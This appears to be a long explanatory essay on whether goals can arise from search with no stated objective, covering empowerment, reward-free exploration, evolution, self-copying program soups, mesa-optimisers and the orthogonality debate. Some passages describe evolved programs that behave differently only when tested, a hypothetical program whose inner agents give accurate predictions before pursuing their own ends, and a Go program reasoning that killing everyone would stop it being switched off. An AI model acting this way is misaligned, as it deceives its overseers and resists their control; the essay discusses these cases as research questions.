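Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005, rewards an agent for keeping many future states within reach. It is the greatest amount of information that the agent's next n actions could carry about the state that follows them. If the result of every action is certain, this is log₂ of the number of different states the agent can reach. Suppose a robot on a grid can stay put or move one square in any of four directions. In two actions, it can reach 13 squares from the middle of an open floor (3.7 bits),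 6 squares from a corner (2.6 bits), and only its own square if it is locked in a one-square cell (0 bits).

A robot that maximises empowerment will therefore leave the corner, even if its owner wants it to stay there. The earlier results on power were about agents that keep their options open because this helps with many goals, whereas this robot's goal is to have options. The designer still has to decide how far ahead to look and which states count as different. If the robot can set a dial to any of 1,000 positions in one action, and each position counts as a separate state, its empowerment next to the dial is about 10 bits.

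### Exploring before anyone names a reward

Reward-free exploration comes closest to search with no goal. An agent explores an unfamiliar environment and records what happens. Someone specifies a reward only after the exploration ends, and a planner then has to find a good policy from the records alone.

Chi Jin and colleagues proved in 2020 that this is possible in environments with a finite number of states. With high probability, a single set of records is good enough for every possible reward, in the sense that the planner's policy will earn at most ε less than the best one on average. If there are S states, A actions in each state and H steps in an episode, the number of episodes required is at least proportional to

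H²S²A/ε²,

and their algorithm comes close to this, apart from a higher power of H and some logarithms. When the reward is known from the start, the number of episodes grows only in proportion to S. Not knowing the reward therefore costs roughly another factor of S, which for an environment with 256 states could mean up to 256 times as many episodes.

The extra samples are needed because the records must be accurate enough to evaluate any reward that might be specified. Suppose you roll an unfamiliar die with S sides. Estimating your average winnings from one particular bet to within ε takes about 1/ε² rolls, however many sides there are. Estimating them that accurately for every possible bet requires learning the chance of every side, which takes about S/ε² rolls. If the reward is certain to come from a short list of N candidates, the factor of S largely disappears, and the number of rolls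 grows only with the logarithm of N.

Acting at random would not give the same guarantee. In a 20-step corridor where each step has two doors, one leading on and the other back to the start, a random agent reaches the end about once in a million attempts. Jin and colleagues' algorithm avoids this problem by exploring with temporary rewards that it generates itself, rather than with the user's reward. For each state in turn, it rewards the agent for reaching that state and learns a policy for doing so. It then uses all these policies to collect its records.

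The records from exploration allow the planner to find a nearly optimal policy for collecting coins and another for avoiding them, but provide no basis for choosing between them. If the reward turns out to be constant, every policy is optimal and the exploration was wasted.

### Open-ended for whom?

Lehman and Stanley suggest defining an open-ended system simply as one that continually produces novelty. But a program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on would then qualify, and they concede that an endless series of robots finishing in slightly different parts of a maze would not impress a human observer.

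Measuring disorder doesn't capture what people find interesting. kvfrans's blog post *Thoughts Nov 15* gives the example of milk poured into coffee. Disorder is greatest once the two have mixed completely, but people find the half-mixed cup with its swirls more interesting.

A more careful definition therefore refers to an observer who tries to predict a system's outputs from its earlier ones. The system is open-ended for that observer if later outputs keep getting harder to predict from any fixed stretch of the past, and if seeing more of the past makes any given output easier to predict. Coin flips fail both conditions, because they are all equally unpredictable and watching more of them doesn't help. The counting program fails the first as soon as the observer spots the pattern. A chess program that keeps improving might be open-ended for a strong player who learns from its games, but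 not for a beginner who can't follow them.

An observer can also be a program. Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2024) used an image model, trained on pictures and captions, to search for simulated worlds whose pictures keep changing in ways the model can detect. The model's training determines which changes count, just as the choice of final position as the measure did in the maze.

Some searches with an ordinary objective have also adopted the idea of keeping odd candidates because they may lead to better ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a coding program that repeatedly rewrites its own code. It keeps an archive of its versions, including some with low scores, and chooses which to modify partly by their test results and partly by how few descendants they have. Its score on a set of software repair tasks rose from 20% to 50%, and it did worse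 without the archive. The tests still determined which version was best, but some of the best versions descended from ones that a search keeping only the highest scorer would have discarded.

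## Can a process that was given no goal come to have one?

Natural selection produced eyes and wings, although nobody stated an objective, scored the candidates or decided which to keep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* explains that Darwin's theory accounts for such organs without the designer people once invoked. This seriously challenges the view that a search needs an external standard, because natural selection seems to have supplied its own.

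### Variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction

Natural selection requires that organisms differ, that offspring tend to resemble their parents, and that some organisms leave more offspring because of their differences. Suppose the animals in a population have a light-sensitive patch of skin. In some of them the patch lies in a slight hollow, which helps them tell where a shadow is coming from. If they escape more predators, more of the next generation will have hollows, and some of these will be deeper. Many such steps can lead to an eye, though nothing ever compares the patches with an eye. Selection can also remove eyes. Several kinds of fish that moved into dark caves have lost theirs, probably in part because eyes use energy and are no help in the dark.

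The geneticist George Price found a general formula for such changes. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it as

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

Here z is any measurable trait of the parents, such as height. A parent's fitness, w, is its number of offspring divided by the average number, and Δz is the difference between its offspring's trait and its own. The first term measures selection, and the second measures everything that changes between parent and offspring.

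Suppose four plants are 10, 12, 14 and 16 centimetres tall and leave 0, 1, 1 and 2 offspring. Their average height is 13. The average number of offspring is 1, so these numbers are also the fitnesses. The covariance is the average of fitness times height, minus the product of their averages, or 14.5 − 13 = 1.5. If every offspring is half a centimetre shorter than its parent, the second term is −0.5, and the average height rises by 1 centimetre. If deer eat the taller plants, so that the four leave 2, 1, 1 and 0 offspring, the covariance is −1.5 instead. If each plant leaves one offspring, the covariance is zero.

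The covariance also equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the line that best predicts fitness from the trait. In the first case the variance is 5 and the slope is 0.3, meaning each extra centimetre predicts 0.3 more offspring. This lets us separate what search contributes from what reproduction contributes. Mutation supplies the variation, while the slope depends on things like deer and sunlight. More variation makes selection faster unless the slope is zero, in which case there is no selection for height.

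Price's equation is true by definition, so it doesn't predict what will evolve. Some critics have compared it to a footballer's plan to win by scoring more goals than the other team, but Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly this. The equation defines selection precisely, and the definition ranks organisms by how many offspring they leave. Nobody stated this ranking, so it is an implicit objective. It can differ from one generation to the next, as it did for the ancestors of the cave fish.

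### Does natural selection maximise fitness?

Many biologists go further and treat natural selection as a process that maximises fitness. Fitness here has to mean something like a plain number of offspring, since the average of Price's relative fitness is always 1. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *Fitness maximization*, distinguishes four versions of the claim and argues that none of them implies any of the others:

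| | Where evolution stops | Which way it moves |
|---|---|---|
| The population's average fitness | Only where the average is at a peak | Towards a higher average |
| Individual organisms | Only where each has the best trait available to it | Towards every organism having the best trait available |

The claims about average fitness hold in simple models, such as those where a single gene matters, mating is random and an organism's fitness doesn't depend on how common its type is. They don't hold in general. In 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran built a model with two genes in which selection alone lowers average fitness. This can happen because sexual reproduction reshuffles genes, so a gene that helped a parent may harm its offspring when combined with different genes.

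Average fitness can also fall when organisms compete. Suppose each tree competes for light with one neighbour. Two short trees produce 10 seeds each, and two tall trees produce 7 each, because they use energy to grow trunks that could have gone into seeds. A tall tree next to a short one produces 12 seeds, and the short one produces 4. A tree therefore produces more seeds if it is tall, whether its neighbour is tall or short, so tallness spreads until every tree is tall and the average has fallen from 10 seeds to 7.

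This only seems to contradict the biologist Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. The theorem equates the rise in average fitness due to changing gene frequencies with a variance, which can't be negative, but it leaves out how a gene's effects change as it spreads. When half the trees are tall, tall trees average 9.5 seeds and short ones 7, so the overall average is 8.25. If offspring inherit their parent's height, about 58% of the next generation will be tall. The average then falls to 8.03, because more trees have tall neighbours. It would have risen to 8.44 if tall and short trees had kept producing the same numbers of seeds as before. *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* describes how results of this kind undermined the old reading of Fisher's theorem, that populations always become better adapted.

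The claims about individuals fit this case better, since each tall tree is doing the best it can given its neighbours, but they are harder to apply to sickle-cell anaemia. One copy of the gene responsible protects against malaria, while two copies cause the disease. Where malaria is common, selection keeps the gene at a low frequency, so some people are born with two copies and many with none. The population has stopped evolving even though not everyone has the best available trait. The biologist Peter Hammerstein compares this state to a temporary stop on a streetcar line. A new mutation might someday protect against malaria without causing the disease, and evolution would then move on towards a stop that depends less on genetic detail.

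Alan Grafen's Formal Darwinism project tries to justify describing individuals as maximisers by proving links between changes in gene frequency and the choice of a best strategy. The philosopher Samir Okasha and others have questioned how far these links support what field biologists assume. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch concludes that the links don't establish a biologically significant principle, and suggests looking for principles that hold under particular conditions. *Defining fitness in an uncertain world*, a later paper in the project, covers more kinds of population but doesn't prove explicit results about maximisation. *The purpose of adaptation* defends the weaker claim that organisms come to look as if their purpose were to maximise fitness, though they may not fully achieve it.

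The claim that selection favours some organisms over others in each generation is easier to accept than the claim that it keeps raising a single quantity. The weaker claim is enough to explain how eyes evolved.

### Self-copying programs from random code

Biology starts with organisms that already reproduce, but in *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) asked whether reproduction could arise where nothing reproduces and no program receives a score. Their programs were strings of 64 bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. In the programming language BFF, ten of these 256 values are instructions, such as "move the pointer", "add one" or "copy a byte from here to there".

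The procedure was as follows:

1. Fill a "soup" with 131,072 random programs.
2. Pair the programs at random and join each pair end to end.
3. Run the joined string as a single program for a limited number of steps. Instructions and data share the same memory, so the program can overwrite any part of itself.
4. Split the string in half, return both halves to the soup, and repeat from step 2.

One round of this is an epoch. In most runs the researchers also changed a few bytes at random. If a program arises that copies itself over its partner, there are then two of it, and soon many more. A soup full of near-copies can be compressed much further than a random one, which is how the researchers detected a takeover. They ran each of four versions 1,000 times:

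| Version | Epochs | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16,000 | 40% |
| No random changes, fixed pattern of pairings | 16,000 | About 50% |
| Stopped early | 128 | 0.3% |
| Stopped early, with one hand-written self-copier added | 128 | 22% |

The early stops suggest that self-copiers were rarely present at the start, and the version without random changes shows that they can arise without mutation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another.

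Whether self-copiers emerged depended heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and self-copiers took over almost every soup within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, which has only one kind of instruction, the shortest self-copier the researchers could write was 60 bytes long. They designed a variant that allowed one of 25 bytes, but random soups in both languages stayed random after billions of executions. A self-copier added by hand often took over, so self-copiers could spread in these soups even though none had arisen there.

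### Finding a self-copier and spreading it

A follow-up by a team that includes two of the original researchers separates these steps more carefully. In *Computational Life*, a self-copier counted only once it had spread. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a test that recognises one as soon as it appears. The test runs a program next to random bytes several times in a row, in several separate trials, and checks whether at least 48 of its 64 bytes come through reliably. They then compared the soup with simply generating random programs:

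| Source of the programs | Average number tested before finding a self-copier |
|---|---|
| Interactions in the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes in the proportions that the soup writes them | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Interaction beat uniform random sampling by a factor of about six, but the best random sampling beat interaction by a factor of about 53 because it used what the researchers knew about copying. For instance, the value 64 makes it easier to place the two pointers at the starts of the two programs. A gentler random process that changed only about one byte in 200 at each step also beat interaction when it used the best mix of bytes.

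A run of 16,000 epochs gives programs about two billion chances to change, while a starting soup contains only 131,072 programs. This difference weakens the earlier conclusion about where self-copiers come from. The early stops show that the starting soup is too small a sample, but random sampling might still succeed if it went on as long. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), the computer scientist John Koza had already noticed that random search could find self-copying programs in Lisp.

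However, self-copiers can take over only if programs interact. If programs change independently, a self-copier can't spread, and the researchers notice it only because they wrote a test for it. In the soup, it spreads without any test by overwriting its neighbours. When Knierim and colleagues cancelled interactions that combined copied pieces in too many stages or from too many sources, self-copiers still appeared but didn't take over.

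The soup does have a standard that favours some programs over others, and it comes from the rules. Programs can write over one another in a limited space, so a program that copies itself tends to replace one that doesn't. The researchers specified these rules but not the outcome. If they had given each program protected memory, a self-copier would have had nowhere to put its copies.

### When a task competes with copying

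In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) added a stated task to such a soup. They divided 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each into 32 groups and assigned each group a polynomial to calculate. A program that gave correct answers for three inputs had up to a 100% chance of running with a partner, minus a penalty for using many steps, while a program that failed had a 30% chance. Passing the test didn't copy the program, which still had to copy itself.

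The first self-copiers to spread used all 32 bytes for copying. As they took over, the number of tasks solved fell, because they displaced programs that could calculate but not copy. Later self-copiers used an instruction that copies a whole block of memory, so they needed only a few bytes for copying and had room for calculation, and the number of tasks solved rose. These compact copiers also took over when there were no tasks, though more slowly, because random changes were less likely to break them.

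The penalty for using many steps also led many programs to stop as soon as they had the answer. A few stopped early only during the test, although nobody had asked for programs that could tell when they were being tested. These programs checked a value that was always zero when they ran with a partner and usually non-zero during the test.

Giving a single task more computing power helped less than changing how programs were paired or copied. When all 524,288 programs worked on one polynomial, 32 times as many as in one group, they solved only simple ones, at most 15 of the 32. The divided soup did far better when about one pairing in twenty was with a program drawn from the whole population, because solutions to easy tasks could then spread to groups with harder ones. Another version solved more of the harder tasks by having the system copy programs, so they no longer needed their own copying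 code. The original soup reached its solutions by a wider variety of routes, but making programs evolve their own copying is a handicap if the only aim is to calculate the polynomials.

### A ball, a tree and a building crew

The soups tend towards takeover, although they have no agent that pursues it. Flint's definition of an optimising system covers cases like this because it depends on whether the whole system moves from a wide range of states, which he calls the basin of attraction, to a small target set and recovers from disturbances. *The ground of optimization* also discusses how many kinds of disturbance a system can survive, whether we can separate the part that does the optimising from the part it acts on, and how small a change would give the system a different target.

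Imagine a building crew in a sealed site with food, materials, a blueprint and a reason to follow it. If someone knocks down a wall at night, the crew will rebuild it the next day. The crew, a ball in a bowl and a tree all qualify, but they differ on Flint's other questions:

| System | Recovers from | Fails after | What would change its target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | A push | A push over the rim | Reshaping the bowl |
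| Tree | Losing branches or even its trunk | Losing its roots | Changing the DNA in all its cells |
| Building crew | Losing a wall | Losing its materials | A new blueprint |

Only the crew has a written objective; the ball just moves and the tree just grows. We can't divide the tree into an optimiser and a thing being optimised, because the whole tree does the growing. Flint thinks the ball differs from more capable systems only in degree. If we add a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom of the valley, the ball will get there even if someone builds a barrier in its way. But someone could now also send the ball to the top by changing a few bits of the robot's memory.

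By this definition, a BFF soup is a fairly unreliable optimising system. It can reach a state full of self-copiers from many random starting points and despite random changes, but 60% of standard runs had not done so after 16,000 epochs. A SUBLEQ soup can reach such a state from far fewer starting points, in practice only those that already contain a self-copier. Biological evolution as a whole fits the definition less well, because the traits that help organisms survive and reproduce change as predators, prey and climates do.

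### Who picks the target set?

One objection is that whether something counts as an optimising system depends on who draws the boundaries. Flint says a satellite is not one, because it doesn't return to its orbit after a push. But air resistance slowly brings down a satellite in a low orbit, so from a wide range of orbits it tends to become wreckage on the ground, and it qualifies if we take that as the target. If the satellite has thrusters that correct its course, the target can be the original orbit when we count the thrusters as part of the system, but it is the wreckage again when we count them as a disturbance.

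It is also unclear how small a target set has to be. The universe tends towards a state in which matter and energy are spread out almost evenly, but nearly all its possible states are like that. Flint therefore says it is not an optimising system, or at most an extremely weak one. Someone else might call it a very strong one, because it brings almost everything to the same kind of state.

These objections show that one system can have several targets, depending on how we describe it, but not that it can have any target we like. If someone claims that a ball in a bowl is heading for the rim, letting go of the ball will show that they are wrong. Flint's definition is therefore more demanding than one that lets an observer attribute any goal that fits past behaviour, though the observer must still choose which of the system's tendencies to describe.

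### When selection builds something with its own goal

A search with one objective can also produce a system that pursues a different one. Hubinger and colleagues call such a system a mesa-optimiser if it runs its own search, and they call the process that produced it the base optimiser. Their main argument for expecting mesa-optimisers is that one compact search, which needs an objective, takes up less room than a separate solution for each problem. Wentworth gives the same argument for expecting general-purpose search. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* quotes Hubinger and colleagues' version and disputes it.

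Human beings are the usual precedent. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but people want food, company, music and many other things, and often use contraception. Wanting sweet food was a good guide to nutrition when sugar was rare, and people kept the desire after sugar became cheap. Evolution therefore produced creatures that plan for goals other than maximising the number of their descendants.

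*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* objects that the comparison with evolution may not apply to neural networks. A genome is far too small to list the connections in a brain, so evolution had to find compact recipes, while a modern network has room for an enormous number of separate rules. Search also takes computing time, so a network that must answer within a fixed number of steps may do better by applying learned rules of thumb than by comparing many possible actions. DeepMind's AlphaStar beats nearly all human players at the video game StarCraft II, probably without comparing many options before each move, whereas the company's AlphaZero can examine tens of thousands of chess positions.

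The post makes an exception for problems like random mazes, which have few regularities to exploit. Work by Thomas Bush and colleagues in 2025 fits this exception. They studied a network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto marked squares, where a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network had no built-in planner, but they found that it represented future moves internally and that altering these representations changed what it did. This is good evidence that training can produce planning, but not that the resulting plans serve a different goal from the one the training rewarded.

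The comparison with people has also been disputed in the discussion of the post. One commenter doubts that the genome's small size explains why people search, since searching is useful in any case. The post's author replies that humans owe their success more to language and imitation than to individual planning. If so, evolution is a weaker precedent for mesa-optimisers, though people's aims would still differ from what selection favoured.

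In the mazes with red doors, a network that seeks doors and one that seeks red things get the same score, so longer training on those mazes can't select between them. Which one appears depends on the starting point and on what kind of solution the training method finds first. If the programmers add some blue doors, the network that seeks red things will lose points. More search helps to find a network that scores well, but the mazes and the reward determine which differences between networks affect the score.

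### Searching every program

A more ambitious argument starts from the set of all programs. There are about 10¹⁵⁴ programs of 64 bytes, and even more that are longer. A complete list of sufficiently long programs would include some that pursue goals, so a large enough search might produce a goal that nobody specified.

The list would certainly contain programs that pursue goals, but those goals would conflict. For each program that steers towards doors, another usually steers away from them, and the two may differ only in the direction of one comparison. Completing the list gives no reason to return either program. If a test rewards finding doors, the first program will pass, and the test is then the reason to return it.

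The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a subtler possibility in 2016. Suppose we search all programs for those that predict some data, and trust the shorter ones more. A short program might simulate an entire world, with inhabitants who work out that someone is using their world to make predictions. They could make the early predictions accurate, then choose later ones to serve their own ends. A search that selected only for accuracy would then have found a program containing agents with other aims.

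There are good reasons to doubt that this would happen in practice. The program would have to simulate a world long enough for intelligent life to evolve, which is far beyond any real computer. It would also have to specify where in that world to look for the predictions, which makes it longer and so less trusted. Even if it happened, the inhabitants' aims would come from the conditions in which they evolved, and their program would be noticed because it passed the accuracy test.

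A more practical risk is that candidates could interfere with one another when a search has to run them to score them. The self-copiers that Knierim and colleagues found by random sampling did not affect the other samples, because each program was tested separately. If the programs had shared memory, a self-copier could have overwritten its competitors before their scores were compared. The search would then have selected for copying as well as for what the programmer had specified.

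## Could enough search discover what is worth aiming at?

The standards described so far came from a programmer's code, a person's taste, the rules of a soup or the conditions in which organisms live. Moral realists think that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them, which would provide another standard. If relieving a stranger's agony is worth doing even when nobody wants to do it, some actions are better than others independently of anyone's goals. There may then be a best possible action, and a powerful enough reasoner might find it, much as a mathematician finds a proof.

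This objection accepts that "best" needs a standard, but denies that a person, a test or a selection process has to supply it. The standard would already exist, so the reasoner's computing power wouldn't create it. But a search that began without a goal could end with the right one.

### Can reason choose ends?

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that reason works out facts and the relations between ideas, while desires and feelings set our aims. In his view, it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Someone with this preference might wrongly believe that the finger would survive the end of the world, but that would be a mistake about the facts.

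Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of AI, took a similar view in *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983), where he called reason "a gun for hire". He held that reasoning about what to do needs values among its premises, because no conclusion about what should happen follows from facts alone. You can use a bus timetable to work out how to get to the hospital or the beach, but studying it for longer won't help you decide which trip to make.

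This instrumental view has one rule, which is to take the means to your ends. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997) that the rule depends on some further principle about ends. Suppose a man with toothache says he wants to be rid of the pain but never rings the dentist. If his end is whatever he is pursuing, then his end is to avoid the dentist, and he is following the rule. By the same reasoning, nobody could ever break the rule, so it wouldn't guide anyone. To say that the man is making a mistake, we have to treat getting rid of the pain as an end he ought to pursue even while he neglects it.

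A follower of Hume can reply that the man's own more lasting desires have this authority. Korsgaard goes further, arguing that anyone who acts for reasons is committed to valuing humanity in themselves and in others. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that there could be a thoroughly coherent Caligula who aims to maximise suffering. Korsgaard's argument about means seems sound, but such a Caligula could accept it too.

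Derek Parfit held that our reasons come from facts about the things we want, not from our wanting them. If your hand is on a hot stove, your reason to move it is how the burn feels. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over much milder pain on Wednesday. He has his facts right and gets what he prefers, yet he seems to be making a mistake that is hard to explain on the instrumental view.

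Petersen discusses an answer by the philosopher Sharon Street, who calls her version of this character Hortense. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified on the day and try to cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Her plans conflict with one another, which is open to criticism even on the instrumental view. Street also describes a being who really isn't troubled by pain on Tuesdays, and whose preference therefore seems odd but not irrational. Parfit could still ask why Hortense objects on the Tuesday, and the obvious answer is how the pain feels.

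### From a moral truth to an action

For a search to discover its own goal in this way, three claims have to be true:

- **Existence:** there is a standard of what is worth pursuing that doesn't depend on what anyone wants.
- **Discovery:** a good enough reasoner can find out what it is.
- **Motivation:** a reasoner that finds out will act on it.

People can accept some of these claims and reject others. The philosopher J. L. Mackie denied in 1977 that objective values exist, but thought that if they did, knowing them would be enough to motivate anyone. Externalists about motivation, many of whom are moral realists, hold that a moral belief motivates only people who also want to do what is right.

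| | Existence | Discovery | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hume | No, morality depends on human feeling | Not by reason alone | Only with a desire |
| Simon | Leaves open | Only with values among the premises | Leaves open |
| Mackie | No | Nothing to find | Yes, if there were such values |
| Korsgaard | Yes, in what acting for reasons requires | Yes | Yes, if the agent is rational |
| Parfit | Yes | Yes | Only if the agent is rational |
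| Realist externalists | Yes | Yes | Only with a desire to do right |

A program could discover what is worth aiming at and still not aim at it. Suppose it is objectively true that 01100101 is the eight-bit string most worth returning. A program could discover this and still return 11111111 because its selection rule picks the string with the most ones. More search may give the program stronger evidence of this truth, but that evidence affects which string it returns only if the selection rule takes account of what is worth returning.

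Internalists, by contrast, hold that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without having some motivation to do it. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, argues that even if this is true, someone could understand ethics without being motivated to act on it, because internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. A professor might write excellent papers on ethics, give friends sound moral advice and feel no inclination to follow it. Most internalists accept that such a person could exist, and deny only that the professor's "I ought to" is a genuine moral judgement. Internalism is likewise compatible with an AI that says killing is wrong and then kills everyone, since internalists could say that the AI had not really judged killing to be wrong.

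Many internalists also hold a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. Even in those people, other motives can be stronger. An AI might not meet the condition.

Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of metaethicists (philosophers who study the nature of morality) accepted or leaned towards realism and 41% towards internalism. The share holding both views could therefore be anywhere from 7% to 41%. It would be about 27% if the views were unrelated, but Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would make it lower.

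### What would count as finding a moral truth?

A search for moral truth has to score its candidates, like any other search. Mathematicians check proofs and physicists compare predictions with experiments. Moral philosophers usually ask whether a theory is consistent and whether it fits the judgements they are most confident about.

Suppose one candidate is the theory that we should always maximise total pleasure. A powerful reasoner could work out that the theory sometimes implies we should kill one healthy patient to transplant the organs into five others. To count this against the theory, the reasoner must also judge that killing the patient is wrong. A reasoner with the opposite judgement could run the same search and count the result in the theory's favour.

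Realists can reply that physicists also have to trust their observations, yet nobody concludes that the mass of the electron depends on what physicists want. Needing a standard of evidence doesn't make the truth subjective, and a standard for what to believe is not yet a goal for what to do. But more search can help only if the reasoner already has a standard that tracks moral truth. If its starting judgements are badly wrong, a more thorough search may only find a theory that fits them better.

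A designer could give an AI the goal of doing whatever is morally right and leave it to find out what that is. *Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018) discusses Nick Bostrom's suggestion that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, might understand moral rightness better than we do. The designer supplies the motivation, and the search only has to discover what is right. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) warns that if there are no moral facts, or nobody can know them, the AI may mistake arbitrary claims for facts. It might settle on the Golden Rule. If Alice prefers cake and Bob prefers pie, Alice would follow that rule literally by serving Bob cake.

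### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that learning more does not by itself determine an agent's goals. His orthogonality thesis is that an agent of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal, meaning one it pursues for its own sake. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

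The thesis fits Hume's view but doesn't require it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. It might also work so differently from people that it has nothing like beliefs and desires. Bostrom can accept that moral facts exist, and even that they motivate everyone who fully understands them, because an agent could plan extremely well without being able to understand them fully.

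Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He grants that Parfit's man may be irrational, but doesn't accept that the man must be unintelligent. This definition makes the thesis easier to defend but narrower. Someone who thinks reason can judge ends could accept everything Bostrom says about intelligence and still deny that intelligence in his sense covers all of reason.

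The thesis comes in several strengths. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes the claim that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal from the stronger claim that creating such an agent is no harder than working towards its goal. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip, we would have no special difficulty seeing how to make a lot of them. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could use the same reasoning.

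Neither version implies that a dangerous goal is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people defend the claim that such a goal is possible, then rely on a stronger claim, which exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. Tarsney's version in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) avoids this because it is limited to the claim that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee it will have any particular final goal, including the objective moral good.

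### Armstrong's oracle

Armstrong argues in *General Purpose Intelligence* that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any goal. His claim does not cover goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, or goals so complicated that consulting them would cripple the agent.

His argument starts with AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that maximises whatever reward it receives. Nobody could build AIXI, but we can imagine giving it some goal G and asking it to design an agent that pursues G in the real world. Anyone who thinks that no capable real-world agent could have goal G must hold that AIXI would fail, and that a human society would fail too, even with a million years, huge resources and a strong desire to succeed.

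Another of his arguments concerns an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. If we connected it to an AI with human-level ability and goal G, that AI would ask what each available action would lead to, then take the one that best achieves G. The combination would be a superintelligent agent with goal G, built in much the same way as Tallinn's planner with an added main loop. Even if the oracle knew every moral truth, the AI would not need to ask about them.

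Armstrong separates two ways the thesis could be false. One is convergence, in which every superintelligence people design ends up with one of a few goals. The other is incompleteness, the weaker claim that large categories of goals are out of reach. Armstrong finds convergence very unlikely because it would have to occur even if the designers knew about it and did everything they could to prevent it. He concedes that his argument is weaker against incompleteness.

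The oracle argument is persuasive if prediction and choice can be separate parts of a machine. It applies less well to systems that learn both together. Armstrong accepts that his arguments don't prove the thesis for agents we could actually build.

### Why would the thinking stop there?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to combining the orthogonality thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI would escape human control. They think both claims are true but use "intelligence" in different senses. In their view, the thesis holds for instrumental intelligence, the ability to serve a given goal, while escaping human control would take general intelligence like ours but greater.

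Müller and Cannon imagine a superhuman Go program that realises it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. To think of this, the program has to consider the world beyond the board. Müller and Cannon ask why it would then never think that some things matter more than winning at Go. They argue that people can revise their goals after reflection, so a program far more capable than us should be able to as well.

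They also compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow orders, with a general, who has to decide which battles matter and may give one up to win the war. But defenders of orthogonality already expect an intelligent agent to revise a goal, such as winning a battle, when it serves a further goal, such as winning the war.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that judging a goal requires a criterion. Suppose an AI that wants paperclips considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It still wants paperclips while it considers this, so it will judge each goal by how many paperclips would result, and its present goal will usually lead to more. In strange cases, switching would lead to more paperclips, so the AI would switch. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy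 every paperclip unless the first AI adopted the new goal, and promise 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did.

Häggström grants that the Go program could consider whether killing everyone is bad, but he points out that intelligence also involves rejecting false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then it is false that killing everyone is bad, other things being equal. He recognises that this reading makes value relative to the program's goal. If "bad" instead means "reduces pleasure minus suffering", the program could agree that killing everyone is bad and still have no reason to care. He thinks this discovery could change the program's goal only if moral realism were true along with cognitivism, the view that moral judgements are beliefs that can be true or false, and internalism, the view that moral judgements motivate those who make them.

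Müller and Cannon anticipated both replies. They say that anyone who assumes all goals are equally good should state and defend that assumption. They also doubt that moral insight without motivation is possible, and point out that anyone who relies on that possibility no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. They may be right that the thesis is then unnecessary, but that doesn't make the program safer, because its behaviour depends on what motivates it.

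### Learning a goal too complicated to write down

Petersen's challenge starts from how much a goal like "maximise paperclips" leaves open. It is unclear whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody can ever use because all the paper and all the people have become clips. Programmers can't settle every such question in advance, so the AI has to learn the details of its goal.

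This raises a puzzle that Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the AI corrects its final goal by some standard, that standard was its real final goal all along. If it has no standard, the change is arbitrary and the AI hasn't learned anything. Petersen's solution is for the AI to seek coherence, the best overall fit between its beliefs and its partly specified aims, with all of them open to revision. Ebenezer Scrooge may have done something like this when he came to value good cheer over money. We could say that he changed his final goal, or that he had always wanted to be happy and learned what happiness involves.

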